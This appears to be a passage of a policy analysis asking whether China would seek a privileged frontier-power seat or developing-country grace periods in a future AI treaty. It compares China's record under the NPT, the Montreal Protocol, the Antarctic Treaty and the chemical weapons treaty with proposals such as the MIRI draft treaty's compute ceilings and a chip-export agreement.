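# Would China seek a frontier power's seat or a developing country's terms in an AI treaty?

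## How treaties give some states extra rights and others more time

China holds two kinds of standing in international agreements. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear arms, it is one of five states that may lawfully possess them. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, it calls itself a developing country, a status that brings longer deadlines and lighter commitments. Kanth (2025) reported in *Trade* that Premier Li Qiang described China as "a responsible major developing country" in September 2025. China has not had to choose between the two kinds of standing, because nuclear weapons and trade fall under separate treaties. An agreement on artificial intelligence could cover both security and economic growth, and its drafters would have to decide how to classify China.

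A tiered regime is an agreement that gives its members different rights or duties according to their class. In a tiered regime for AI, China might seek a frontier seat, meaning membership in a small group of leading AI states with special rights, such as a veto, a permanent council place, or permission to train models that other states may not train. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) China might instead seek developing-country terms, meaning later deadlines, lighter duties, money or technical help. It might also try for both, or refuse to join any agreement that ranks its members. Older treaties contain both kinds of terms, and their clauses show how a state qualifies and how long the advantage lasts.

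### The five nuclear-weapon states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has since taken), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had exploded its first device in October 1964. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no other state could qualify by testing. India, which exploded a device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has stayed out.

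Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states are privileged because no matching ban applies to them, though no clause grants them a right to their arsenals. Article I gives them a narrower obligation not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state build its own.

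The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules also favor the five nuclear-weapon states. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting the material to weapons. The treaty doesn't require the five to accept them. All five have since signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but these apply to civilian sites that the governments themselves put forward.

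The other members got promises in exchange. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them all to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. People often describe it as the five's promise to disarm, but it is looser than that and doesn't apply only to the five. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must conclude these talks as well as hold them. However, the article sets no deadline or warhead numbers, so a nuclear-weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and still argue that it complies.

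The arrangement is also very hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all of the five and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The same states must also ratify it before it takes effect. The treaty was first set to last 25 years, after which a conference would decide its future, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. A dissatisfied member cannot move itself into the other class, but it can leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

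### Ten extra years under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it gives poorer countries that qualify, known as Article 5 parties, more time to do so. Under the current wording of *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), a party qualifies if it is a developing country whose yearly consumption of the main controlled substances (chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans) was below 0.3 kilograms per person, either when the protocol took effect for it or at some later point up to 1 January 1999. It could then delay the control measures by ten years, a fixed period known as a grace period.

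A per-person limit favours populous countries. At 0.3 kilograms per person, a state of one billion people could consume just under 300,000 tonnes a year and still qualify, while a state of five million would not qualify at 1,500 tonnes. During the delay, an Article 5 party still had to keep its consumption within 0.3 kilograms per person. Its later cuts were measured against either its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country that used little in 1987 therefore had room to increase its consumption, and some reason to do so, before the baseline years ended.

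UNEP's *Article 5* in its original 1987 wording contained the ten-year delay, but on finance it contained only an undertaking to "facilitate" aid, credit and access to substitutes. The parties created a financial mechanism in 1990. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, a Multilateral Fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties, meaning the extra expense of complying, and the other parties contribute according to the UN's scale of assessments. The fund has paid to close factories, convert others to different technology and train customs officers.

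Under the amended Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. A party that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because it lacks this support may notify the secretariat. Nobody may then invoke the non-compliance procedures against it until the next meeting of the parties has dealt with the case. This is a stronger protection than extra years alone because it also protects poorer parties if richer ones do not pay.

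A grace period ends, at least on paper, while the nuclear privilege has no expiry date. In practice, though, negotiators have written new delays for each new family of chemicals. For HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, Article 5 parties had to freeze consumption in 2013 at the 2009–10 average, cut it to 32.5 per cent of that level by 2025 and reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. For HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate, Article 5 parties have two schedules. Most froze consumption in 2024 and must cut it to 20 per cent of their baseline by 2045, while the treaty's parties may let others start in 2028 and reach 15 per cent in 2047.

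The parties decide by name which countries count as developing. They adopted a list at their first meeting in May 1989, recorded in Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989). In UNEP's *Decision III/5*, they later accepted Turkey as developing because the World Bank, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN Development Programme all classified it that way. They also asked a working group to write general criteria, but the group recommended having none. Since UNEP's *Decision IV/7*, the parties have judged applications one at a time.

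### Leniency in trade and climate law

Special and differential treatment is the WTO's term for provisions that give developing members longer deadlines and lighter commitments. The WTO counts more than 140 of them across its agreements. Some serve purposes other than delay. The secretariat's six categories, listed in a University of Adelaide policy brief, include provisions to increase developing countries' trade opportunities and to safeguard their interests. The WTO has no consumption test and no list of developing countries. Members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing, according to the WTO's guide to the status, but other members may challenge a country's use of a particular provision.

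Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, best known from climate law, all states share a duty but owe different amounts of effort. The 1992 UN climate convention includes the principle and an annex listing the industrialised countries, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for countries in that annex. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the principle, but under it every party sets its own target. Unlike a grace period, the principle has no date when the different treatment ends.

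### Label, benefits, seat and duties

People arguing about China's status often lump together at least four things. The *label* is the name of the class, such as "developing country". The *benefits* are the time, money and lighter commitments that the rules attach to the label. A *seat* is a place in the body that decides, or a vote that the others cannot override. The *duties* are what a state owes because it holds the seat or belongs to the leading class, such as paying for others or making cuts before they do.

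A state can be classed as a developing country without getting all the benefits. South Africa obtained that status under the Montreal Protocol after it promised not to ask the protocol's fund for help with commitments that developed countries had made before the parties' ninth meeting, according to the decision published by UNEP. At the WTO, a country that calls itself developing does not automatically get the tariff preferences that some rich members offer, because those members choose the recipients. Similarly, in September 2025 China continued to call itself a developing country but gave up claims to new benefits, according to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, written for Sweden's trade board.

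Seats are less tied to great-power status than the NPT would suggest. Under the Multilateral Fund, developing-country status brings decision rights as well as more lenient terms. The Fund's Executive Committee has seven developed and seven developing members, and China held one of the developing-country seats in 2025. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so the developing countries as a group can block the donors.

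Seats on the IAEA's board depend partly on technical capability. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a board of 35 on which 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. States without nuclear weapons can hold one of the 13 seats, and Japan and Canada regularly do. An amendment to the NPT requires the consent of every treaty party on the board, so a non-nuclear-weapon state can veto an amendment while it sits there.

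The duties vary just as much. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states take on few duties in return for their position. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, and they share with every other party a promise to negotiate on disarmament. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries must cut ozone-depleting substances first and finance developing countries' compliance. An AI treaty could copy either arrangement. It could exempt frontier powers from inspection, or it could open their largest data centres to inspectors and charge them for other countries' safety work. A government might well want a frontier seat on the first terms and refuse it on the second, so whether China would want one depends on the duties attached.

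### Where AI stands in late 2026

No binding global agreement sorts states into classes for AI. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not rank parties by their AI capability. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, is far from global. It launched with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

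On 25 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian-proposed draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union had objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian outlet CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), describes 13 points that leave out military uses, call for wider access for developing countries and warn against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December. Even if it passes, the resolution would be a non-binding recommendation.

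There is no treaty on military AI either. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a pledge to hold further discussions on new rules within two years. Around 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

The United States and China have made some progress with each other, agreeing in September to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,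 Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

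China's rank in an AI treaty is still a matter of proposals and bargaining positions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), proposes that members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Hatz warns that such schemes, which depend on a club of advanced states, risk deepening the divide between countries, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime. Wasil and colleagues expect that designers of AI institutions will have to represent global interests while acknowledging the leading AI powers. China could plausibly present itself as either a leading power or a developing country. Analysts have to guess which it would choose from its conduct in older regimes and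 its officials' statements about AI, and the two do not always match.

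## The case that China would want a frontier power's seat

The view that China would want a frontier power's seat rests mainly on its conduct in older international regimes. Proponents argue that China attacks exclusive groups while it is outside them and defends them once it is inside, sometimes by helping to keep others out. They expect China to do the same with AI, softening its current calls for equal access to the technology as soon as it is offered one of a few top places in a treaty.

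### From denouncing the nuclear treaty to defending it

China's objections to nuclear agreements are older than the NPT. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. When China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, its government called that agreement a fraud meant to protect the three powers' monopoly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, China later argued that the NPT was discriminatory and refused to sign it or adhere to it. France also stayed out but promised to act exactly as the members would.

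The treaty that China was attacking had already put it in the privileged class, because China's first test came before the cut-off date. China did not test in order to qualify, since nobody had yet written the clause that set the date. But the clause allowed China to join on privileged terms even 22 years after the treaty entered into force. France was the only other late joiner that could have had the same terms.

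China approached the nuclear non-proliferation regime gradually. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and voluntarily placed civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN says in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* that new circumstances at home and abroad in the 1980s led China to see the treaty as good for world peace and development. Western governments had also imposed sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and Beijing wanted to end its isolation. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. Premier Li Peng announced China's decision in principle to join that August, during a visit by Japan's prime minister. China acceded on 9 March 1992, according to the Nuclear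 Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

China then joined the groups that decide which nuclear goods their members may export, and to whom. In 1997 it entered the Zangger Committee, whose members keep a "trigger list" of equipment that they will export only under IAEA safeguards. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a stricter body that exporting states had set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The NSG works by consensus, so joining gave China a veto over new members.

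China used that position to oppose India's membership. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, even though India was outside the NPT, and China voiced doubts but did not block the decision. When India applied to join in 2016, however, China insisted that the group first agree on how to treat any applicant outside the NPT, and that year's plenary meeting in Seoul ended without admitting India. Some other members also wanted criteria first, but China was the most prominent opponent.

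China has been more relaxed about the group's rules with Pakistan. NSG members are supposed to sell reactors only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which Pakistan does not. China has kept building reactors there, arguing that an agreement from before 2004 covers them, though the United States disputes this for the later units. China has therefore upheld the distinction between members and non-members more consistently than the rules on what members may sell.

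More recently, China has cited the NPT against other countries. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the pact goes against the treaty's object and purpose because nuclear-weapon states would transfer reactors and tons of weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. At the NPT's review conference in May 2026, China objected to a non-nuclear-weapon state's remarks in favour of acquiring nuclear arms, according to CGTN (2026), which did not name the country.

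Like China, France rejected the NPT, joined in 1992 and has defended it since. This similarity makes the forecast for AI somewhat more reliable, because the forecast rests on how privileged states usually behave rather than on a theory of Chinese character. It also means that the record cannot show how badly China wants rank. By 1992 the NPT offered China a privilege with almost no new burden, and most governments would have accepted that.

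### A research station in exchange for a vote

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also has two classes of member, but a state can move from one to the other. Consultative parties make decisions by consensus, so any of them can block a measure. The other parties may attend meetings but have no part in the decisions, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *List of Parties*. To become a consultative party, a country must do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a station or sending an expedition.

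China joined the Antarctic Treaty on 8 June 1983 as a non-consultative state. That September it sent a delegation to the treaty meeting in Canberra. Guo Kun, one of the delegates, later recalled that when the meeting came to a vote, the chairman struck his gavel and asked the non-consultative states to go outside for coffee. Guo said he felt humiliated each time. His recollection appears in Huanqiu's *40年前,我们为什么一定要在南极建立长城站?*, an article marking the fortieth anniversary of the station he went on to lead. An English-language retelling, Our China Story's *Legend of Guo Kun*, describes him as "ousted from the conference".

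Guo's account fits the rules of the time. China had no part in decisions, and the consultative parties only began inviting other members to their regular meetings in 1983. But the details about the gavel and the coffee come from one participant's memory, and his mention of a vote is imprecise because the meetings decided by consensus. The English version also overstates the exclusion, since Guo himself says the delegates left while decisions were made and could come back afterwards.

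India's position made the exclusion harder to accept. India had joined the treaty in August 1983, two months after China, but it had already sent expeditions. The consultative parties admitted it and Brazil on 12 September, just as the Canberra meetings were starting. *China Goes to the Poles* (Wang 2007) quotes Hu Qili, a senior Communist Party official, who complained, "Even India has established an independent station". Hu thought a major power such as China should have one too. He also called a station a foothold for a future struggle over control of the continent, and worried that people would question the expense while so much of China was undeveloped.

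The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the project in June 1984. A party of 591 left Shanghai by ship that November, and Great Wall Station opened on King George Island on 20 February 1985. In The Press' *N.Z. group criticises Chinese in Antarctic* (1985), a New Zealand campaigner said China had built the base to gain "an entry ticket to the treaty as a full member", and she urged the existing parties to think hard before letting it in. They gave China consultative status on 7 October 1985, less than eight months after the station opened.

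China's Antarctic station is better evidence than the NPT that China wants a seat among the leading powers, because China was poor and had to pay for its place. But it only shows how China enters a group, and building a station is a small burden compared with the limits an AI treaty might impose.

### Status or plain interest

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko offer a general explanation in *Status Seekers* (2010), an article on how China and Russia responded to American dominance. Social psychologists have found that people want their groups to compare well with others, and the article applies this finding to states. A state unhappy with its rank can adopt the leading states' practices to get into their clubs (social mobility). If the clubs look closed, it may try to outdo the leaders on the same measures (social competition) or seek esteem on a different one, for instance as a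 model of development (social creativity). Larson and Shevchenko conclude that China and Russia are more likely to help with global governance when doing so raises their standing.

The Antarctic station looks like a nearly pure case of social mobility. China learned what the club required for membership, built the station and applied to join. Its 1964 nuclear test is closer to competition, and its accession to the NPT in 1992 is closer to mobility.

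However, self-interest explains most of the same events. Joining the NPT gave China legal recognition as a nuclear power without requiring it to give up any warheads. When China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997, Jiang Zemin was about to visit Washington, and a 1985 US-China agreement on civilian nuclear trade still could not be implemented until the US president certified China's record on proliferation, which Bill Clinton did in January 1998. India is a rival that has a border dispute with China, while Pakistan, which also applied to the NSG in 2016, is a close partner. China also had something to gain in Antarctica, because talks on mining there had opened in 1982 and only consultative parties could block their outcome. Hu Qili gave both kinds of reason for building a station there.

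Separating the two motives requires a case in which a country had to give up something significant for good standing. The closest is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids nuclear explosions by all countries, including the five recognized nuclear powers. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in test data. China was still among the first countries to sign. Military advantage alone would have been a reason not to sign, so concern for its reputation probably counted. But China had finished its last series of tests eight weeks earlier, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists it as a signatory that has not ratified. The United States hasn't ratified either. China gave up something for its standing when it signed, but it kept a way out by not ratifying.

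China might accept a frontier power's seat in an AI treaty even if the seat's duties outweighed the benefits of its powers, provided China values rank for its own sake. If it decides by its other interests, its negotiators will want to know what the seat would let them do.

### A council of two

The fullest answer so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose staff believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and no government has adopted it. The draft specifies what China would gain and give up.

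The draft creates an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspect sites) and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Every new council decision needs consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases the head of that body may change a technical limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states can attend the council's discussions by invitation, where they get information and a chance to speak, much as the lower class of members does in the Antarctic meetings.

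The draft's main limits are compute thresholds, meaning limits on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban for every party |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban for every party |
| Above 10^22 FLOP and within the bans | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
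| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

The technical body could authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to the council's veto.

A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10^24 would take the same chips about a hundred weeks. The draft therefore also requires any larger cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, so that someone with a small hidden cluster could still train a banned model, but only very slowly.

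The draft's ceiling on training compute is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's limit, to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. They count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling as of mid-2025. They set it low because better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of computing each year, and they wanted a margin of safety.

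Article IV gives China its most striking power. No training run above 10^22 FLOP may begin until inspectors representing the United States and China are physically at the site and have approved it in writing. Either country's inspectors may refuse or demand changes, so a Chinese official could stop a run in France, India or California. The NPT gives China nothing comparable, since China has no say over how American laboratories design warheads. Article IV names the two countries, so a state that later joined the council would not automatically gain the same right.

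The council might grow beyond two members. Scher and colleagues leave its membership to negotiation and expect the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and states with large economies or armed forces, to join the treaty only if it suited their interests. Some of them would presumably ask for seats. Each new member with a veto would make China's seat less exclusive but would not reduce its power to block decisions.

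In a milder proposal for privileged seats, Wasil and colleagues suggest permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the countries that lead in AI, and they name the United States and China as the two leading powers. One of their precedents is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 41-member Executive Council reserves some of each region's places for the states with the most advanced chemical industries. A seat of that kind would give China a regular voice but no veto.

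### A chip agreement that starts without China

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would not automatically give China a high rank. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" explicitly based on the nuclear treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety and security rules. Chips take the place of uranium because large-scale AI training depends on them and very few companies can make them.

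Under Belfield's proposal, China would start outside the agreement. He builds it on the American export controls of October 2022, which mainly aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. He notes that the key suppliers are in the United States and four of its partners (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and that the agreement needs only this small group to work. China could later gain access to chips if inspectors verified its assurances. Belfield presents this as an improvement on the controls, which he says cut off all access to advanced chips.

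But access to chips would not give China a frontier power's seat. Belfield writes in the same paper that the agreement would "continue and deepen" a situation in which China is kept from competing at the cutting edge. The agreement would also reinforce his proposed US-led joint AI project, which he thinks is unlikely to admit adversaries because of the risk of espionage. China's position would resemble that of the non-nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspection under the NPT and receive supplies in return.

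In a later phase of Belfield's plan, exported chips could carry a component that needs regular electronic approval from another party. Without that approval, the chips would slow down or stop. If China relied on imported chips, it would then be training its models on equipment that foreign governments could disable under rules it had not helped write.

Belfield acknowledges that critics may see an unfair divide between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not, and that China could find the scheme antagonistic. In her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz describes an earlier case, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority while only the United States had the bomb. She summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American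 dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible later, when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. To Beijing, the Secure Chips Agreement would look much like the Baruch Plan. The MIRI draft is closer to the superpowers' bargain in the NPT, except that it restricts the two leading powers as well as everyone else.

### Limits that fall hardest on the leaders

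That exception is the main objection to inferring what China wants from its nuclear record. China's privilege under the NPT is to keep its weapons while accepting only light, voluntary inspection. Even its Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access, is only partial, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. China has also refused to join three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, so it has never had to open its missile bases to American inspectors, and meanwhile its arsenal has grown. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China* profile lists about 600 warheads, as well as some 300 new missile silos that came to light in 2021 and 2022.

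The MIRI draft would take away much of what makes China a frontier power. Chinese companies would have to stop training their best models, while the ban would have little effect on a country with no large AI industry. China would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and show the technical body the code and data for each monitored run. The draft limits what inspectors can copy and forbids them to remove storage devices, but the inspectors would still include Americans. As one of the council's two members, China would also have to help pay for the whole system, because the draft charges the regular budget only to council members.

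Nuclear history gives some support to the view that China would accept the inspections that come with a frontier power's seat. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He concludes that data centre inspections could become no harder to accept than nuclear inspections if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. But the superpowers accepted nuclear inspections when each wanted to limit the other's arsenal, and China has not yet made such a bargain over its own nuclear weapons.

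The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent for China itself. It bans the weapons for all members, and China ratified it in 1997. China regularly sits on the OPCW's Executive Council, but the seat doesn't entitle it to keep chemical weapons or exempt it from inspection. A member cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours, as Wasil and colleagues explain, so China could not protect itself with its own vote. China has therefore already accepted a council seat along with a total ban and intrusive inspection. However, chemical weapons had limited military value for China by the 1990s, and no member called for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Frontier AI is worth far more to China, and inspectors would be in its data centres all the time.

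Those who think China would still take the seat point to what it would gain from the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under the treaty both countries would stop, and China would no longer have to worry about an American breakthrough it could not match. That might be worth a lot to the country in second place, even if it lost its own best models.

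The veto adds some protection. Article III of the draft gives the council the power to approve challenge inspections and requires consensus for its new decisions. On a plain reading, China could block a challenge inspection at a Chinese site. Regular inspections and American intelligence gathering would continue, but China would have more protection than it has at the OPCW. It could also stop the technical body from lowering the compute thresholds further or banning new kinds of research.

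A veto is less useful to a member that wants looser rules. If China decided after five years that the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP was too low, it would need American consent to raise it. China's own veto could block new burdens but could not remove the original ones. A place in the negotiations would therefore be worth more to China than the veto, because the parties would set the thresholds, write the inspection rules and decide who sits on the council. China had no such place when others wrote the NPT, and it was fortunate that the drafters chose a cutoff date that suited it.

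China could not count on the same luck with AI. It qualified for its rank before the other members recognised it, with a bomb in the nuclear case and a research station in the Antarctic one. If China expects an AI treaty to reserve seats for the countries that lead when talks begin, it has a reason to train larger models before negotiating.

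## The case that China would want a developing country's terms

China has behaved differently in treaties that limit an industry. It joined both the ozone treaty and the climate convention as a developing country, and got later deadlines for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals and no binding target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A treaty on frontier AI would also limit an industry, so on this view China would ask for similar terms, such as extra years before a ceiling on training applied to its companies, help with the cost of complying, and a promise that the leading countries would stop first.

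A developing country's terms would spare China most of the burdens that come with a frontier seat in the MIRI draft. With a grace period, Chinese companies could keep training for some years while richer countries paid. China would not get a veto over American training runs, but it has never had one.

### Joining the ozone treaty once it came with money

China did not join the Montreal Protocol when other governments concluded it in 1987. Its refrigerator production was growing fast, and CFCs were the cheap, familiar coolant. When the parties met in London in June 1990 to tighten the rules, China was one of 42 non-party states that sent delegations, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

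Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, told the meeting that the protocol's 60 parties already accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries outside the protocol were doing little damage so far, but Tolba worried about their growth. He said that two newly industrialising countries among them held over a third of the world's people, and that such countries needed incentives to skip CFCs as they developed. He did not name the two, but only China and India were big enough.

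China had about 1.1 billion people at the time, and outside the treaty it had no limit. Under the treaty's limit for developing countries of 0.3 kilograms per person, it could still have used some 340,000 tonnes a year, roughly a third of what the whole world used in the late 1980s.

Donors responded with money, some of it conditional on who joined. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, offered at least $9 million towards a three-year programme, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became parties. The parties likewise set the whole fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. One large potential donor agreed to the scheme but said it should not set a precedent for other issues. Two years later the climate convention also obliged the richest countries to help poorer ones pay.

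According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, developing countries, including China and India, agreed under the London bargain to give up CFCs entirely, with a deadline ten years later than that of developed countries. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, according to ChemLinked's *China officially accept the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2021).

The order of events suggests that the money mattered, but China also faced pressure over trade. The London amendments also tightened the rules on trade with countries outside the protocol, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, so a country that hoped to export refrigerators could lose customers by staying out. It is hard to say whether the money or the trade rules decided the matter for China.

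China later became the Multilateral Fund's largest recipient. The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In a 2013 agreement, it promised China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030. China's environment ministry says the country had phased out 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by 2024, half of the total for all developing countries (Hou 2025, *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances*).

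China stopped making CFCs for most uses in July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline, but its enforcement was weaker. Atmospheric scientists later traced around half of an unexpected rise after 2012 in emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, and the authorities cracked down on illegal producers. If China cited this record to ask for a grace period in an AI treaty, it could fairly claim that it met its CFC deadline, but other governments would want their own means of checking compliance.

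### Ten years behind on HFCs

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to HFCs and again classed China as a developing country. The table compares China's limits with those of most developed countries, using the dates in UNEP's *Annex F* and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

| From | Most developed countries | China |
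| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 10% below baseline | No limit |
| 2024 | 40% below | Freeze at baseline |
| 2029 | 70% below | 10% below |
| 2034 | 80% below | 10% below |
| 2035 | 80% below | 30% below |
| 2036 | 85% below | 30% below |
| 2040 | 85% below | 50% below |
| 2045 | 85% below | 80% below |

China makes its first 10 per cent cut ten years after the developed countries and reaches 80 per cent eleven years after them. In 2029, the developed countries must be 70 per cent below their baseline, while China has to be only 10 per cent below its own.

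The baselines widen the gap. Developed countries measure their cuts from their average HFC use in 2011–13 plus 15 per cent of their baseline for the older HCFCs, while China measures its cuts from its average use in 2020–22 plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. Because China's baseline years came after the 2016 deal, higher use by its companies in those years would raise the starting level for later cuts. China accepted the amendment in June 2021, with a year and a half of its baseline period left.

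China is also the world's largest producer of HFCs, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. It qualified for the later schedule anyway, because the protocol's test for a developing country was based on consumption per person in the 1980s and 1990s. This is probably the best precedent for the view that China could lead in a technology and still get a developing country's terms.

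But China accepted the earlier of the two developing-country schedules, while ten countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, are on the later one, according to a UNEP fact sheet.

The delay may also be worth less than it looks. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, argue that a faster phase-down would cost both developed and developing countries less than the present schedule. If they are right, China negotiated extra time that its own companies would do better not to use. A government can still have good reason to want the extra time, since it doesn't know how quickly substitutes will get cheaper, and a late deadline doesn't stop anyone from moving early.

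### When a rising power can hold out

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* that China helps to build some international regimes and obstructs others, depending on how well it would do without the agreement and whether the agreement could work without China.

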